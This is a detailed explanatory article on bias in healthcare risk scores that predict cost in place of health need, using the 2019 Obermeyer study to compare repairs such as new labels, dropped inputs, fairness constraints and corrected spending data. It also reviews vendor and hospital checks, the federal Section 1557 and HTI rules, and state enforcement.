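In the same paper's test on a national health survey, death within five years had the smallest difference between Black and White participants of the mortality labels tested, at 0.60, compared with 1.00 for death within one year. Five-year mortality may still be the wrong label for a program meant to identify who will need help next year. AEquity also works only for labels that sort patients into categories, and it can't show why two groups differ.

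A developer could still use it to drop the worst candidates with little effort, then train a model on each remaining label and take every model through steps 3 to 6.

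## Changing the label, the inputs or the spending data

The most direct way to fix label bias is to train the model on a different label. To measure how much difference this makes, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on the hospital's patients. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost, and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. None used race as an input. The researchers trained each model on a random two-thirds of the data, tested it on the rest, and looked at the patients in the top 3% of its predictions.

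| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Patients in the top 3% by predicted cost accounted for 16.5% of spending, so they cost about 5.5 times the average. Those in the top 3% by predicted conditions cost about 4 times the average. Based on the averages for the whole sample, the two groups cost roughly $42,000 and $31,000 per patient. The patients selected by predicted conditions therefore cost about $11,000 less each, but they were sicker, with about 6.3 active conditions each instead of 4.5.

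This trade would be bad for an insurer forecasting its budget, but it is good for a care management program, which can't prevent most of the spending it gives up. The share of avoidable costs the program might prevent is nearly the same under both labels (18.7% and 18.2%), and the difference could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of 0.3 points.

A program that has to show savings might prefer avoidable cost as its label, since the model trained to predict it identified the most avoidable spending and still selected more Black patients than the total-cost model. But avoidable cost also depends on where people go for care. Black patients at this hospital had higher emergency costs than equally ill White patients, which may partly explain why their share of the patients selected rose.

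The choice of label matters more when places are scarcer. Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated filling a program with 1.3% of patients, the share the hospital actually enrolled. Selecting patients by predicted conditions instead of predicted cost lowered the group's share of all costs from 10.0% to 6.7%, raised its share of all conditions from 4.7% to 7.6%, and raised the proportion of the group who were Black from 17.2% to 29.2%.

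The cost model trained on the hospital's own data selected a group that was 14.1% Black, compared with 17.7% for the commercial score. These results don't support retraining a vendor's cost model on local patients as a fix.

### Mixing health and cost in one label

Obermeyer and colleagues worked with Optum on repairing the commercial model. They kept its sample, inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. In Optum's national data, the number of excess conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, fell from 48,772 to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

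The article doesn't give the index's weights, but the earlier cost equation shows why some bias would remain. Let *w* be the weight on a patient's number of conditions *H*, and divide cost *C* by *b*, the cost of one condition, so that both parts are in the same units:

*L* = *wH* + (1 − *w*)*C*/*b*

At equal need, an underserved patient costs *d* less, so her index is lower by (1 − *w*)*d*/*b*. If the score is calibrated on the index in both groups and the residuals are equal, the gap in need between the groups at the same score is the same amount. With *d* = $1,800 and *b* = $2,000, the gap is 0.9 conditions when the label is cost alone, 0.45 when the weights are equal, and 0.14 when *w* is 0.84. Some of the gap remains as long as the index includes any cost.

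The 84% figure probably also flatters the repair, because the test counted recorded conditions and the new label was partly a measure of health. Suppose records miss half a condition more for underserved patients. The index then inherits that error, and the true gap is

0.84 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.9 = 0.56

An auditor would see the recorded gap fall by 84%, from 0.40 to 0.06, while the true gap fell by only 37%, from 0.90 to 0.56. Checking blood pressure and blood sugar at equal scores would help show whether this had happened, but Obermeyer and colleagues report those results only for the original score.

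It isn't clear whether Optum ever sold the repaired version. In 2019 the researchers hoped to include the improvements in a future round of development. In February 2024, Obermeyer testified that the repaired algorithm was much less biased, but that it was "not totally clear" whether the company was selling that version or the original (Senate Finance Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026). Obermeyer added that none of the companies with such algorithms had publicly disavowed them.

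In the written testimony *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) states more definitely that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today", but doesn't name them or give the basis for the claim. The 84% improvement therefore comes from an experiment, and nobody has published an audit showing the same improvement in a deployed product.

### Using fewer inputs

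A developer who has only a cost label can still choose the model's inputs. If two equally ill patients have the same input values, the model has to give them the same score, even if one will cost less. But it is hard to know which inputs to remove.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general result about this. Let *Y* be true need, *X* the inputs that the developer will certainly use, and *Z* an extra input. One model predicts the proxy label from *X* alone, and the other predicts it from *X* and *Z*. Both predict the proxy as well as their inputs allow. The difference between their average squared errors, measured against true need, is

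(error with *Z*) − (error without *Z*) = *V* − 2*K*

*V* is how much the larger model's predictions vary among patients with the same *X*, so it can't be negative. *K* is the covariance between those predictions and true need, also among patients with the same *X*. Adding *Z* therefore helps only if 2*K* is greater than *V*. If *K* is zero or negative, any change that *Z* makes to the predictions increases the error.

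Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain the result with arrests, a proxy for crime. If two people have the same arrest record and one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offenses but is more likely to be arrested again. Health spending can work the same way. Suppose two patients each cost $5,000 last year, and one of them lives two bus rides from the clinic. She was probably sicker, since her care cost as much despite the longer journey. She will also tend to cost less next year than an equally sick patient nearby. A cost model that includes distance may therefore lower her score when it should raise it.

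A corollary gives a simpler rule for a single input, *Z*, that enters the model linearly. Among patients who are alike on the other inputs, if higher values of *Z* go with greater need but lower cost, or the reverse, the developer should leave *Z* out. The same is true if *Z* affects the predictions but is unrelated to need. The developer can calculate the relationship with cost from the data, but usually has to make an assumption about the relationship with need.

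The running example shows how much depends on that assumption. Let *B* be 1 for the quarter of patients who live far from a clinic, and suppose they cost $1,800 less at equal need. Among patients with the same recorded illnesses, suppose those who live far away really have *k* more conditions. If we value need at $2,000 per condition, the theorem gives

(error with *B*) − (error without *B*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(*d*² − *b*²*k*²)

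where *p* is 25%. If *k* is zero, adding distance increases the squared error on need by 607,500, exactly the amount by which it reduces the error on cost. If *k* is 0.5, the increase is 420,000. But if *k* is 1.2, adding distance reduces the error by 472,500. The break-even point is *d*/*b*, or 0.9 conditions. Beyond it, distant patients are so much sicker than their records suggest that they cost more than nearby patients with the same records, and the cost label moves their scores in the right direction.

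The theorem concerns squared error, but a program enrolls patients by rank, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on the released data from the 2019 study. They trained one cost model on 150 inputs, covering current health, past spending, age, sex and race, and another on only the 128 that described current health. They defined high-need patients as those with at least three chronic conditions in the following year. At every program size, ranking patients with the smaller model enrolled more high-need patients and more Black patients.

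This is encouraging for developers who have to use a cost label, but the experiment has limits. It removed past spending and demographics together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the problem. The released data are synthetic. The smaller model's inputs and the measure of need both came from recorded health, so a patient with undiagnosed illness would look healthy on both.

Removing inputs can also do harm by discarding useful information. This happens when cost differs from need only by independent noise, and it can happen even when the label is biased, because an input may contain information about illness that the others lack. For example, last year's spending can show that a patient's kidney disease is severe when the diagnosis code doesn't, and a model without that spending data will rank her with milder cases. Once the label's bias is corrected, it is no longer a reason to drop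 inputs.

For payment models, dropping inputs does more direct harm if it worsens the forecast of spending, which it doesn't always do. McGuire, Zink and Rose (2020), in *Simplifying and Improving the Performance of Risk Adjustment Systems*, removed every input based on drug claims and many based on diagnoses, and still matched or improved on the fit of the federal formula. But they also added reinsurance for very high spending and constraints on the regression, so smaller models might not do as well without these additions.

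Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring true need for a small group of patients, even if there are too few to train a model. If two models each select 500 patients and agree on 400, the developer can review the charts of the 200 patients that only one model selected to see which model selects patients with greater need. This doesn't require a random sample of all patients. If even that review is impossible, the developer can simulate need under a range of assumptions, such as different values of *k*, and see whether the better choice of inputs changes.

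### Adding race when the label is sound

Many people's first reaction to a racially biased score is to adjust for race directly. Whether that helps depends on what the model predicts.

Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that leaving race out of disease predictions harms patients of all races. Manski reasons that a clinician who knows more about patients can divide them into finer groups and choose the best treatment for each. Ignoring a characteristic can never improve those choices, and it makes them worse whenever the best treatment differs between the groups that characteristic would have separated. On this view, it doesn't matter whether race is biological or social, or whether it causes the disease, as long as it improves the prediction.

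Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give an example from the national survey data on diabetes, using the label that includes blood tests and the same 1.5% screening threshold. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the model without race predicted a risk of about 1.15%, so she would not get a test. The real rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2%. A 40-year-old White patient with a body mass index of 20.5 had a predicted risk of 1.9% and a real risk of 1.3%, so he would get a test he probably didn't need. Under the model without race, nearly 14% of all Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of all White patients would get a test whose drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

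Using race raises serious objections even when it improves accuracy. Critics worry that it encourages people to believe in innate racial differences, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that it might. Some patients may find it offensive or fear that doctors will misuse the information. Manski describes a task force of two American kidney organizations that recommended removing race from the standard estimate of kidney function. He doubts that such concerns outweigh the harm that leaving race out does to patients' care, but says he knows of no research on how many Americans share them.

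Manski's argument assumes that the predictions are accurate for the outcome that matters and that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's. A cost-based score for care management meets neither assumption, because it predicts cost instead of health need, and a program with 500 places can't admit one patient without turning another away. Manski quotes advice from Obermeyer and others that race and zip code can help an algorithm that predicts its ideal target, but that an algorithm that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs.

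### Adding race when the label is biased

With a biased label, adding race as an input can widen the gap in illness between groups at the same score. In the running example, a cost model that gives half its weight to last year's spending and half to recorded illness leaves underserved patients with 0.45 more conditions than others at the same score. The model also overpredicts underserved patients' costs, which keeps the gap from being larger. Adding race corrects this error and makes the cost predictions accurate for both groups, but it doubles the gap to 0.9 conditions.

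A lower threshold for underserved patients can offset the lower spending on their care. Suppose a score predicts each group's cost correctly and the program enrolls better-served patients at $7,000. Lowering the threshold to $5,200 for underserved patients would admit people in both groups at 3 conditions. But the hospital has to know that spending on underserved patients is $1,800 lower near the threshold, and the lower threshold would also apply to members of that group who have excellent access to care. If the number of places is fixed, the hospital also has to raise both thresholds until enrollment matches it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that explicit use of race often receives heightened legal scrutiny in the United States.

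When the label is sound, using a different risk threshold for each group can harm patients in every group. In the diabetes example, a single threshold of 1.5% selects 76% of White patients and 93% of Asian patients. To screen 85% of each group, the clinic would need thresholds of about 1% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. It would then test low-risk White patients unnecessarily and miss Asian patients who would benefit. Equalizing the share of diabetes cases that screening misses leads to nearly the same thresholds, 0.9% and 2.5%, and the same problem.

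Requiring equal selection rates would also have made selection at the hospital in the 2019 study less fair. By the earlier estimate, about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients were above the automatic threshold. Setting both rates to 3% would have cut the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 11.9%, although Black patients were sicker than White patients and already had too few places.

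### Fairness constraints on a cost model

A developer can also build a fairness rule into the regression. Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, tested this for payments to health plans. Standard formulas predict too little spending for people with mental illness or substance use disorders, which gives plans a reason to discourage these people from enrolling.

Zink and Rose used 100,000 people with private insurance and predicted their 2016 spending from age, sex and 62 groups of diagnoses recorded in 2015. Of these people, 13.8% had a code for a mental health or substance use disorder, but the formula's own diagnosis groups would have identified only 2.6%. Ordinary regression underpredicted spending for the 13.8% by an average of $1,872 each. The researchers then refitted the model with a constraint that the group's average prediction must equal its average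 spending:

(1/*n*) Σ *ŷᵢ* = (1/*n*) Σ *yᵢ*, over the *n* people in the group

The average underpayment fell to $46, while *R*² fell only from 12.9% to 12.4%. The regression did this by changing the weights on existing inputs, such as raising the weight on schizophrenia by 180%. *Improving risk equalization with constrained regression* examines the same approach using data on 16.5 million people, nearly the whole Dutch population.

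In Zink and Rose's simulations, strict constraints often performed badly when the model left out important variables or had the wrong form, and a softer penalty for underpaying the group did better. Correcting payments for one group can also lead to underpayment for another.

For plan payment, this is still a large improvement with a small downside. But Zink and Rose point out that their fairness measures assume an unbiased label. In a model that scores patients on illness alone, equally ill patients get equal scores, and underserved patients' predicted costs exceed their actual spending by $1,350 on average. A constraint that forced the group's predictions down to its actual spending would put underserved patients lower in the ranking. A constraint that makes a payment model fairer can therefore make a care management score less fair.

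### Correcting the spending data

Designing payments to health plans requires a prediction in dollars, so a count of conditions can't replace cost. In *Data transformations to improve the performance of health plan payment methods*, Bergquist, Layton and colleagues (2019) propose changing the spending data before fitting the formula, so that the data reflect the spending policymakers want instead of the spending that occurred. Their economic model allows for the feedback that Wallace and colleagues warned about, in which low payments and low spending sustain each other.

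In the running example, the correction adds the shortfall to each underserved patient's recorded cost:

*C*\* = *C* + *dB*

An underserved patient with 3 conditions costs $5,200 on average. The adjustment raises this to $7,000, the average for other patients with 3 conditions. If underserved patients are a quarter of the population, average spending rises by $450. A regulator with a fixed budget can subtract $450 from everybody, so underserved patients gain $1,350 and the others lose $450. A program that only ranks patients can skip the subtraction, since it doesn't change their order.

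In an earlier version of the work, *Intervening on the Data to Improve the Performance of Health Plan Payment* (2018), Bergquist, Layton and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives. Adding more inputs to the formula, the usual policy, was the least effective. Changing the data and constraining the regression both worked. The side effects on other groups were generally positive but varied from case to case. According to Zink and Rose, raising payments for mental illness in this way also helped people with several chronic conditions and no mental illness. Among the groups compared, only people with heart disease did slightly worse. Bergquist and colleagues report another application, which dealt with differences in care between richer and poorer areas.

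*A Framework for the Design of Risk-Adjustment Models* calls the desired level "normative spending" and includes more ordinary corrections, such as adjusting for inflation and excluding data errors. Those are easier to agree on than how much to spend on a group that has been getting too little care. A correction for underuse requires somebody to decide what the group's average should have been, whereas a constraint uses its actual average.

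Adding too little to the recorded cost leaves part of the gap. If the true shortfall in the running example is $1,800 and the developer adds only $1,144, a gap of 0.33 conditions remains. The $1,144 is the 2019 study's figure for patients with the same specific illnesses. A flat amount is also wrong if the shortfall grows with illness. If each condition adds $500 less to an underserved patient's cost, the correction should be $500 per condition, or $3,000 for someone with six.

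Correcting the label alone may not be enough if last year's spending is among the inputs, because the shortfall has reduced that spending too. The developer should correct both or drop past spending from the inputs. A higher payment gives a plan less reason to avoid a group, but it doesn't guarantee that the plan will spend the money on that group's care.

Bergquist and colleagues designed the method for plan payment. So far, only arithmetic like this supports using it to choose patients for care management, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues tested new labels on real patients.

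### Choosing a repair

The table compares the repairs on the patients from the running example. It shows the gap in true conditions at equal scores, first if medical records are complete and then if they miss half a condition more for underserved patients. In the second case, the developer also underestimates the spending shortfall, at $800 instead of $1,800, because the patients it compares aren't really equally ill.

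| Model | Gap if records are complete | Gap if records miss half a condition more |
|---|---|---|
| Cost label, accurate for each group | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Index with equal weight on conditions and cost | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Conditions as the label | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cost label, with recorded conditions as the only input | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cost label, with recorded conditions and race as inputs | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cost label after adding the estimated shortfall | 0 | 0.5 |

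Three of the repairs do equally well in this simple case, and the quality of the records limits all three. The choice among them therefore depends mostly on the score's purpose and the data the developer has.

If the score sets payments, the developer should keep predicting dollars. When the formula predicts less than a group actually costs, constraining its predictions to match the group's spending is enough. But if the group's spending is low because it gets too little care, that constraint will keep payments too low, and correcting the spending data is better.

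If the score is used to choose patients and the developer has a reasonable measure of need for nearly everyone, a new label is usually best. It has the strongest evidence and doesn't require anyone to estimate a shortfall for each group. A correction for Black patients does nothing for rural patients of other races who also get too little care, while a label that measures need well can help both groups without the developer having to identify them in advance.

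A developer who can measure need for only a few hundred patients can still use that sample to decide which inputs to drop or to estimate the spending shortfall. Without any measure of need, the best temporary fix is probably to remove past spending and other inputs that mainly reflect access to care, as long as the developer checks plausible assumptions about what those inputs reveal. The developer should add race last, once the label is sound, and keep it only if it improves predictions of need in patients held out of training.

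A hospital that buys its risk score usually can't retrain the model, but it can use its own prediction of illness to choose among patients with similar scores. In the 2019 simulations, doing so nearly doubled the share of chronic conditions the program covered. The hospital would still miss very sick patients whose scores fall below the usual threshold, so it should search there too.

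## Who is responsible for checking: vendors, health systems and regulators

A hospital will look for patients its score misses only if it suspects there are some. After the 2019 study, Optum said its customers were supposed to use doctors' expertise alongside the score. When California's attorney general later asked hospitals about such software, many replied that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that it was ethical and unbiased, according to a letter to federal officials from the California Department of Justice (2026). If the vendor and the hospital each rely on the other to check the score, it can easily go unchecked.

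### Who can see what

The vendor knows the label, the inputs and whose records it used to train the model. The health system has the scores, the list of patients who enrolled, and records of what happened to them afterward, including laboratory results that don't appear in claims. It can audit a score with its own data but usually needs the vendor's help to explain a gap or repair the model.

Some vendors can also run the audit themselves. A company that trains a model on claims also has the following year's claims, including the diagnoses. Optum confirmed the 2019 findings on its own national data after the researchers contacted it, so it evidently had the data to find the problem earlier.

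Patients usually see neither the label nor the outcomes. If our 58-year-old patient's score falls just below the threshold, nobody sends her a refusal she could appeal. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* reports that federal officials pointed patients to their legal right to see their health information. But she would first have to know that she had a score, and she couldn't detect label bias from her own score because that requires comparing groups.

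The California letter also reports that hospitals generally had little insight into how vendors built their models, because vendors treated that information as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this affected bias. The letter doesn't give the number of hospitals behind each finding, and the attorney general wrote it to oppose a federal proposal. Still, hospitals had little to gain by admitting that they relied on vendors' assurances.

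### What to ask before buying

A buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract. These questions cover what it needs to know about a score used to choose patients for care management.

| Question for the vendor | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which recorded variable did you train the model to predict, and over what period? | "Risk" or "future need" isn't an answer. If the label is cost, the buyer should also ask whether it is the billed, allowed or paid amount. |
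| What are the inputs? | Past spending and procedures can carry unequal access into the score. The buyer also needs to know about race, sex, age and disability for legal reasons. |
| Whose records did you use? | A model trained on people with employer insurance may work differently for people on Medicaid. |
| At equal scores, how do groups compare on cost and on health? | Accuracy on cost alone can't show label bias. The results should cover scores near the buyer's threshold. |
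| May we audit the score and publish the results? | A confidentiality clause could keep other customers from learning about a problem. |
| Will you tell us before you change the model? | An audit of the old version may not apply to the new one. |
| What will you do if we find a gap? | The contract could require a version with another label, or let the buyer leave without a penalty. |

The first question matters most and takes the vendor almost no effort to answer. If a vendor refuses, the buyer has good reason to assume the label is cost and to test for the resulting bias.

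A hospital that builds its own model has to answer the same questions itself. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* describes such a hospital as effectively a developer and reports that several academic medical centers adopted a standard form for documenting their models.

### What to monitor afterward

One named person at the health system should be responsible for the score. The medical director of the care management program would be a sensible choice, because they can change the threshold or stop using the score. An analyst can run the audit but often lacks the authority to act on the results.

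A full audit has to wait for a year of outcomes, but the director can count patients at each stage of enrollment every month. Suppose the invented hospital from the audit example gets these results over a year:

| | Group A | Group B | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 405 | 95 | 19% |
| Reached by a nurse | 324 | 60 | 16% |
| Enrolled | 162 | 30 | 16% |

In each group, half the patients nurses reached agreed to enroll. But nurses reached 80% of group A and only 63% of group B, so group B lost places at this stage for reasons unrelated to the score. Calling at different times might help. This hospital also needs a better label, but that wouldn't fix the gap in who nurses reach.

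The director should also keep a record of when doctors overrule the score, because the hospital can't otherwise tell how much its own doctors correct. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests and clinicians' review raised the figure to 84%, so clinicians reversed about 58% of the cases the software hadn't approved. In the 2019 study, by contrast, doctors' choices barely changed the racial makeup of the program.

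Finally, the director should log any change that calls for a new audit, such as a switch to another data source.

### The federal rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a regulation under Section 1557 on "patient care decision support tools", 45 CFR 92.210. The regulation applies to organizations such as hospitals and health insurers, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains. A company that only sells software and receives no federal money generally has no duties under the regulation.

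The regulation has three paragraphs. Paragraph (a) prohibits these organizations from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of such tools. The other two, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), create duties to look for risks and reduce them:

- Under paragraph (b), an organization has an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify its uses of tools with "input variables or factors that measure" any of those six characteristics.
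- Under paragraph (c), it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies under paragraph (b).

The regulation applies to tools for clinical care, so it probably covers a score that helps decide which patients get a nurse and extra appointments, but probably not one that only sets payments to health plans.

Paragraph (b) depends on a model's inputs, but label bias comes from what the model predicts. The two can point in opposite directions:

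| Model | Likely label bias? | Does paragraph (b) cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts cost, with race as an input | Yes | Yes, because of race |
| Predicts cost, with age and sex but not race | Yes | Yes, because of age and sex |
| Predicts cost from past spending and procedures only | Yes | Probably not |
| Predicts a sound measure of need, with race as an input | Little | Yes, because of race |

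A hospital that searched its software only for race would miss the models in the second and third rows. Past spending may be correlated with race, but it can hardly be called a measure of race.

Most claims-based scores use age and sex as inputs, which narrows the gap in the regulation. Paragraph (c) refers to the risk of discrimination from using any tool that paragraph (b) covers, and it does not limit that risk to the characteristics among the tool's inputs. On this reading, a hospital using a cost model with age as an input must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of racial discrimination from the model, though HHS or a court could read the text more narrowly.

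The ban in paragraph (a) doesn't depend on a model's inputs, so it could apply to every model in the table. But it doesn't specify whether an unintended disparity counts as discrimination. That is the central legal question for a cost-based score, since the 2019 study found no sign that anyone meant to disadvantage Black patients.

### Is the rule in force?

Section 92.210 is in force, but there is little sign that anyone is enforcing it. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register lists those parts, and Section 92.210 isn't among them. HHS announced the same day that it would continue to enforce the protections for race, color, national origin, age and disability.

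Organizations had until May 1, 2025, to comply with the duties to identify tools and reduce risk. HHS doesn't appear to have announced any enforcement action under the section since then. Around the deadline, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and become less clear about its enforcement intentions. HHS reorganized its civil rights office again in May 2026. King & Spalding's *HHS Enforcement Restructuring Signals Compliance Risks* discusses enforcement priorities that include parents' access to their children's medical records.

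### The end of the federal disclosure rule

A separate federal rule, called HTI-1 (2024), did require some vendors to describe their models. Starting in January 2025, developers of medical-record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool the software offered. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of them, including the tool's funding source, output, intended use, training data and use of demographic information. People often call the resulting document a *model card*.

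ONC has abolished this requirement in a new rule, HTI-5, which takes effect on December 28, 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropped only 14, but it still removed the model card requirement.

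The old requirement covered only predictive tools within certified software, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. It would not have covered a score that an insurer calculated on its own computers and sent to a hospital. A model card could also leave the label unclear, since a vendor might describe the output as "a risk score from 0 to 100".

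ONC argued that clinicians lacked the time or training to use the model cards, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had consulted one. It also objected that the requirement applied to certified developers but not to other companies selling similar tools. According to Nonalgorithmic, most public comments on the subject opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. The EHR Association (2026), the trade group for record-software vendors, welcomed several of ONC's changes but did not mention model cards.

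There is little evidence that anyone used the cards. The California letter cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. But the respondents were members of a group that promotes transparency, and their ratings don't show that they used the cards. The letter also reports that 36 health systems were using the coalition's own version of a model card, which is better evidence of demand. The requirement had been in effect for less than a year when ONC proposed ending it, so there had been little time for evidence to accumulate.

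ONC also argued that the nondiscrimination rule and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were the proper safeguards, but many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. To comply with paragraph (b) of the nondiscrimination rule, a hospital has to know whether a tool uses race, sex or age, which the model cards disclosed. According to the California letter, removing the cards will make compliance much harder.

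Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Vendors of certified software have already written these cards, so supplying and updating them should cost much less than writing new ones.

### What state officials have done

On October 25, 2019, a day after news of the 2019 study broke, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent. Government Technology reported that they told the company to show that its Impact Pro algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes their view that the results were unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

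The officials thus took a clear position on the question the federal regulation leaves open. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, they relied on a state law that they said prohibits insurers from using or promoting a discriminatory algorithm. But neither department seems to have published an outcome, so it isn't known whether UnitedHealth supplied the proof they demanded.

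California began its inquiry with the hospitals that use such tools. In August 2022, Attorney General Rob Bonta asked 30 hospital chief executives to list their commercial decision-making software by October 15, according to KFF Health News' *After Election Win, California's AG Turns to Investigating Hospital Algorithms*. The request covered tools for population health management, the category that includes most care management scores.

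The main public results are the findings in the 2026 letter. Bonta also issued a legal advisory in early 2025 with examples of what could violate California law. One is using predictions from past claims to decide who gets care, so that patients with a history of poor access lose services while those with good access get more. A cost-based care management score can do this even if race is not an input. The advisory is the attorney general's interpretation, not a court ruling, but it gives California hospitals a more specific warning than the federal regulation does.

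States can also act against vendors directly. The California letter mentions a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a health care AI company over false claims about its products. A state could take similar action against a vendor that sold a cost forecast as a measure of need, but only if the vendor's marketing was misleading.

### Are vendors still predicting cost?

There seems to be no published survey of the labels vendors use, so nobody outside the industry can say how many vendors have stopped predicting cost. The most informed assessment available is still Obermeyer's Senate testimony that many of the biased algorithms remained in use, but it dates from February 2024.

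Product documents show only that practice varies. For example, Cotiviti forecasts cost, while Maryland's score predicts avoidable hospital stays. A vendor can also offer several scores and let each customer choose, so you can't tell from a product's name which label a hospital uses.

A survey of hospitals might not establish what their models predict, because many hospitals apparently don't know how their vendors built them. Someone would have to ask the vendors, and a regulator could require them to answer. New York and California both sent letters in which they could have asked what the model predicts.

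### How much checking to require

One argument against heavier legal duties is their cost. HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $108.1 million a year, which is worth about $1.55 billion today if the savings continue indefinitely. But that figure covers every change in the rule, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost. ONC officials also argue in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that lighter requirements will bring more competitors into the market and give hospitals more choice. More choice would help hospitals avoid biased scores only if they could tell which products were biased.

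Small hospitals have a stronger objection. The invented hospital in the audit example had 400 records near its threshold and estimated a gap of 0.9 conditions with a standard error of 0.25. A hospital a tenth of that size would have 32 records from group A and 8 from group B, with a standard error of

2 × √(1/32 + 1/8) = 0.79

The estimate's 95% confidence interval would run from −0.65 to 2.45, even if every record came from a different patient, so the hospital would have paid for an audit that couldn't distinguish a serious gap from no gap. Missing race data would make the estimate worse, and a small hospital may not employ anyone who can do the analysis.

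The objection is about who should do the work. A vendor could pool data from ten such hospitals to match the precision of the larger one, analyze each version of the model only once, and share the result with all its customers. But without a legal duty or pressure from buyers, it has little reason to look for a problem that might reduce its sales.

A vendor's test can't replace local checks everywhere, because it won't show whether a hospital's nurses reach some patients less often or whether access to care is more unequal in its area than nationally. UC Davis managed its audit with a part-time analyst, so large health systems can reasonably do their own. Small systems could count enrollment by group and leave the statistical comparison to the vendor or a regional partnership.

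A sensible legal minimum would require far fewer than 31 attributes. Vendors would have to publish the label and the results of one test comparing the health of patients with equal scores. This requirement would cover any company selling scores for patient care, even if its software isn't certified, which would also address ONC's complaint that the old rule treated competitors unequally. Buyers could then see whether a product sold to find the sickest patients had been compared with a measure of sickness, though the test would still depend on recorded diagnoses, which have gaps.
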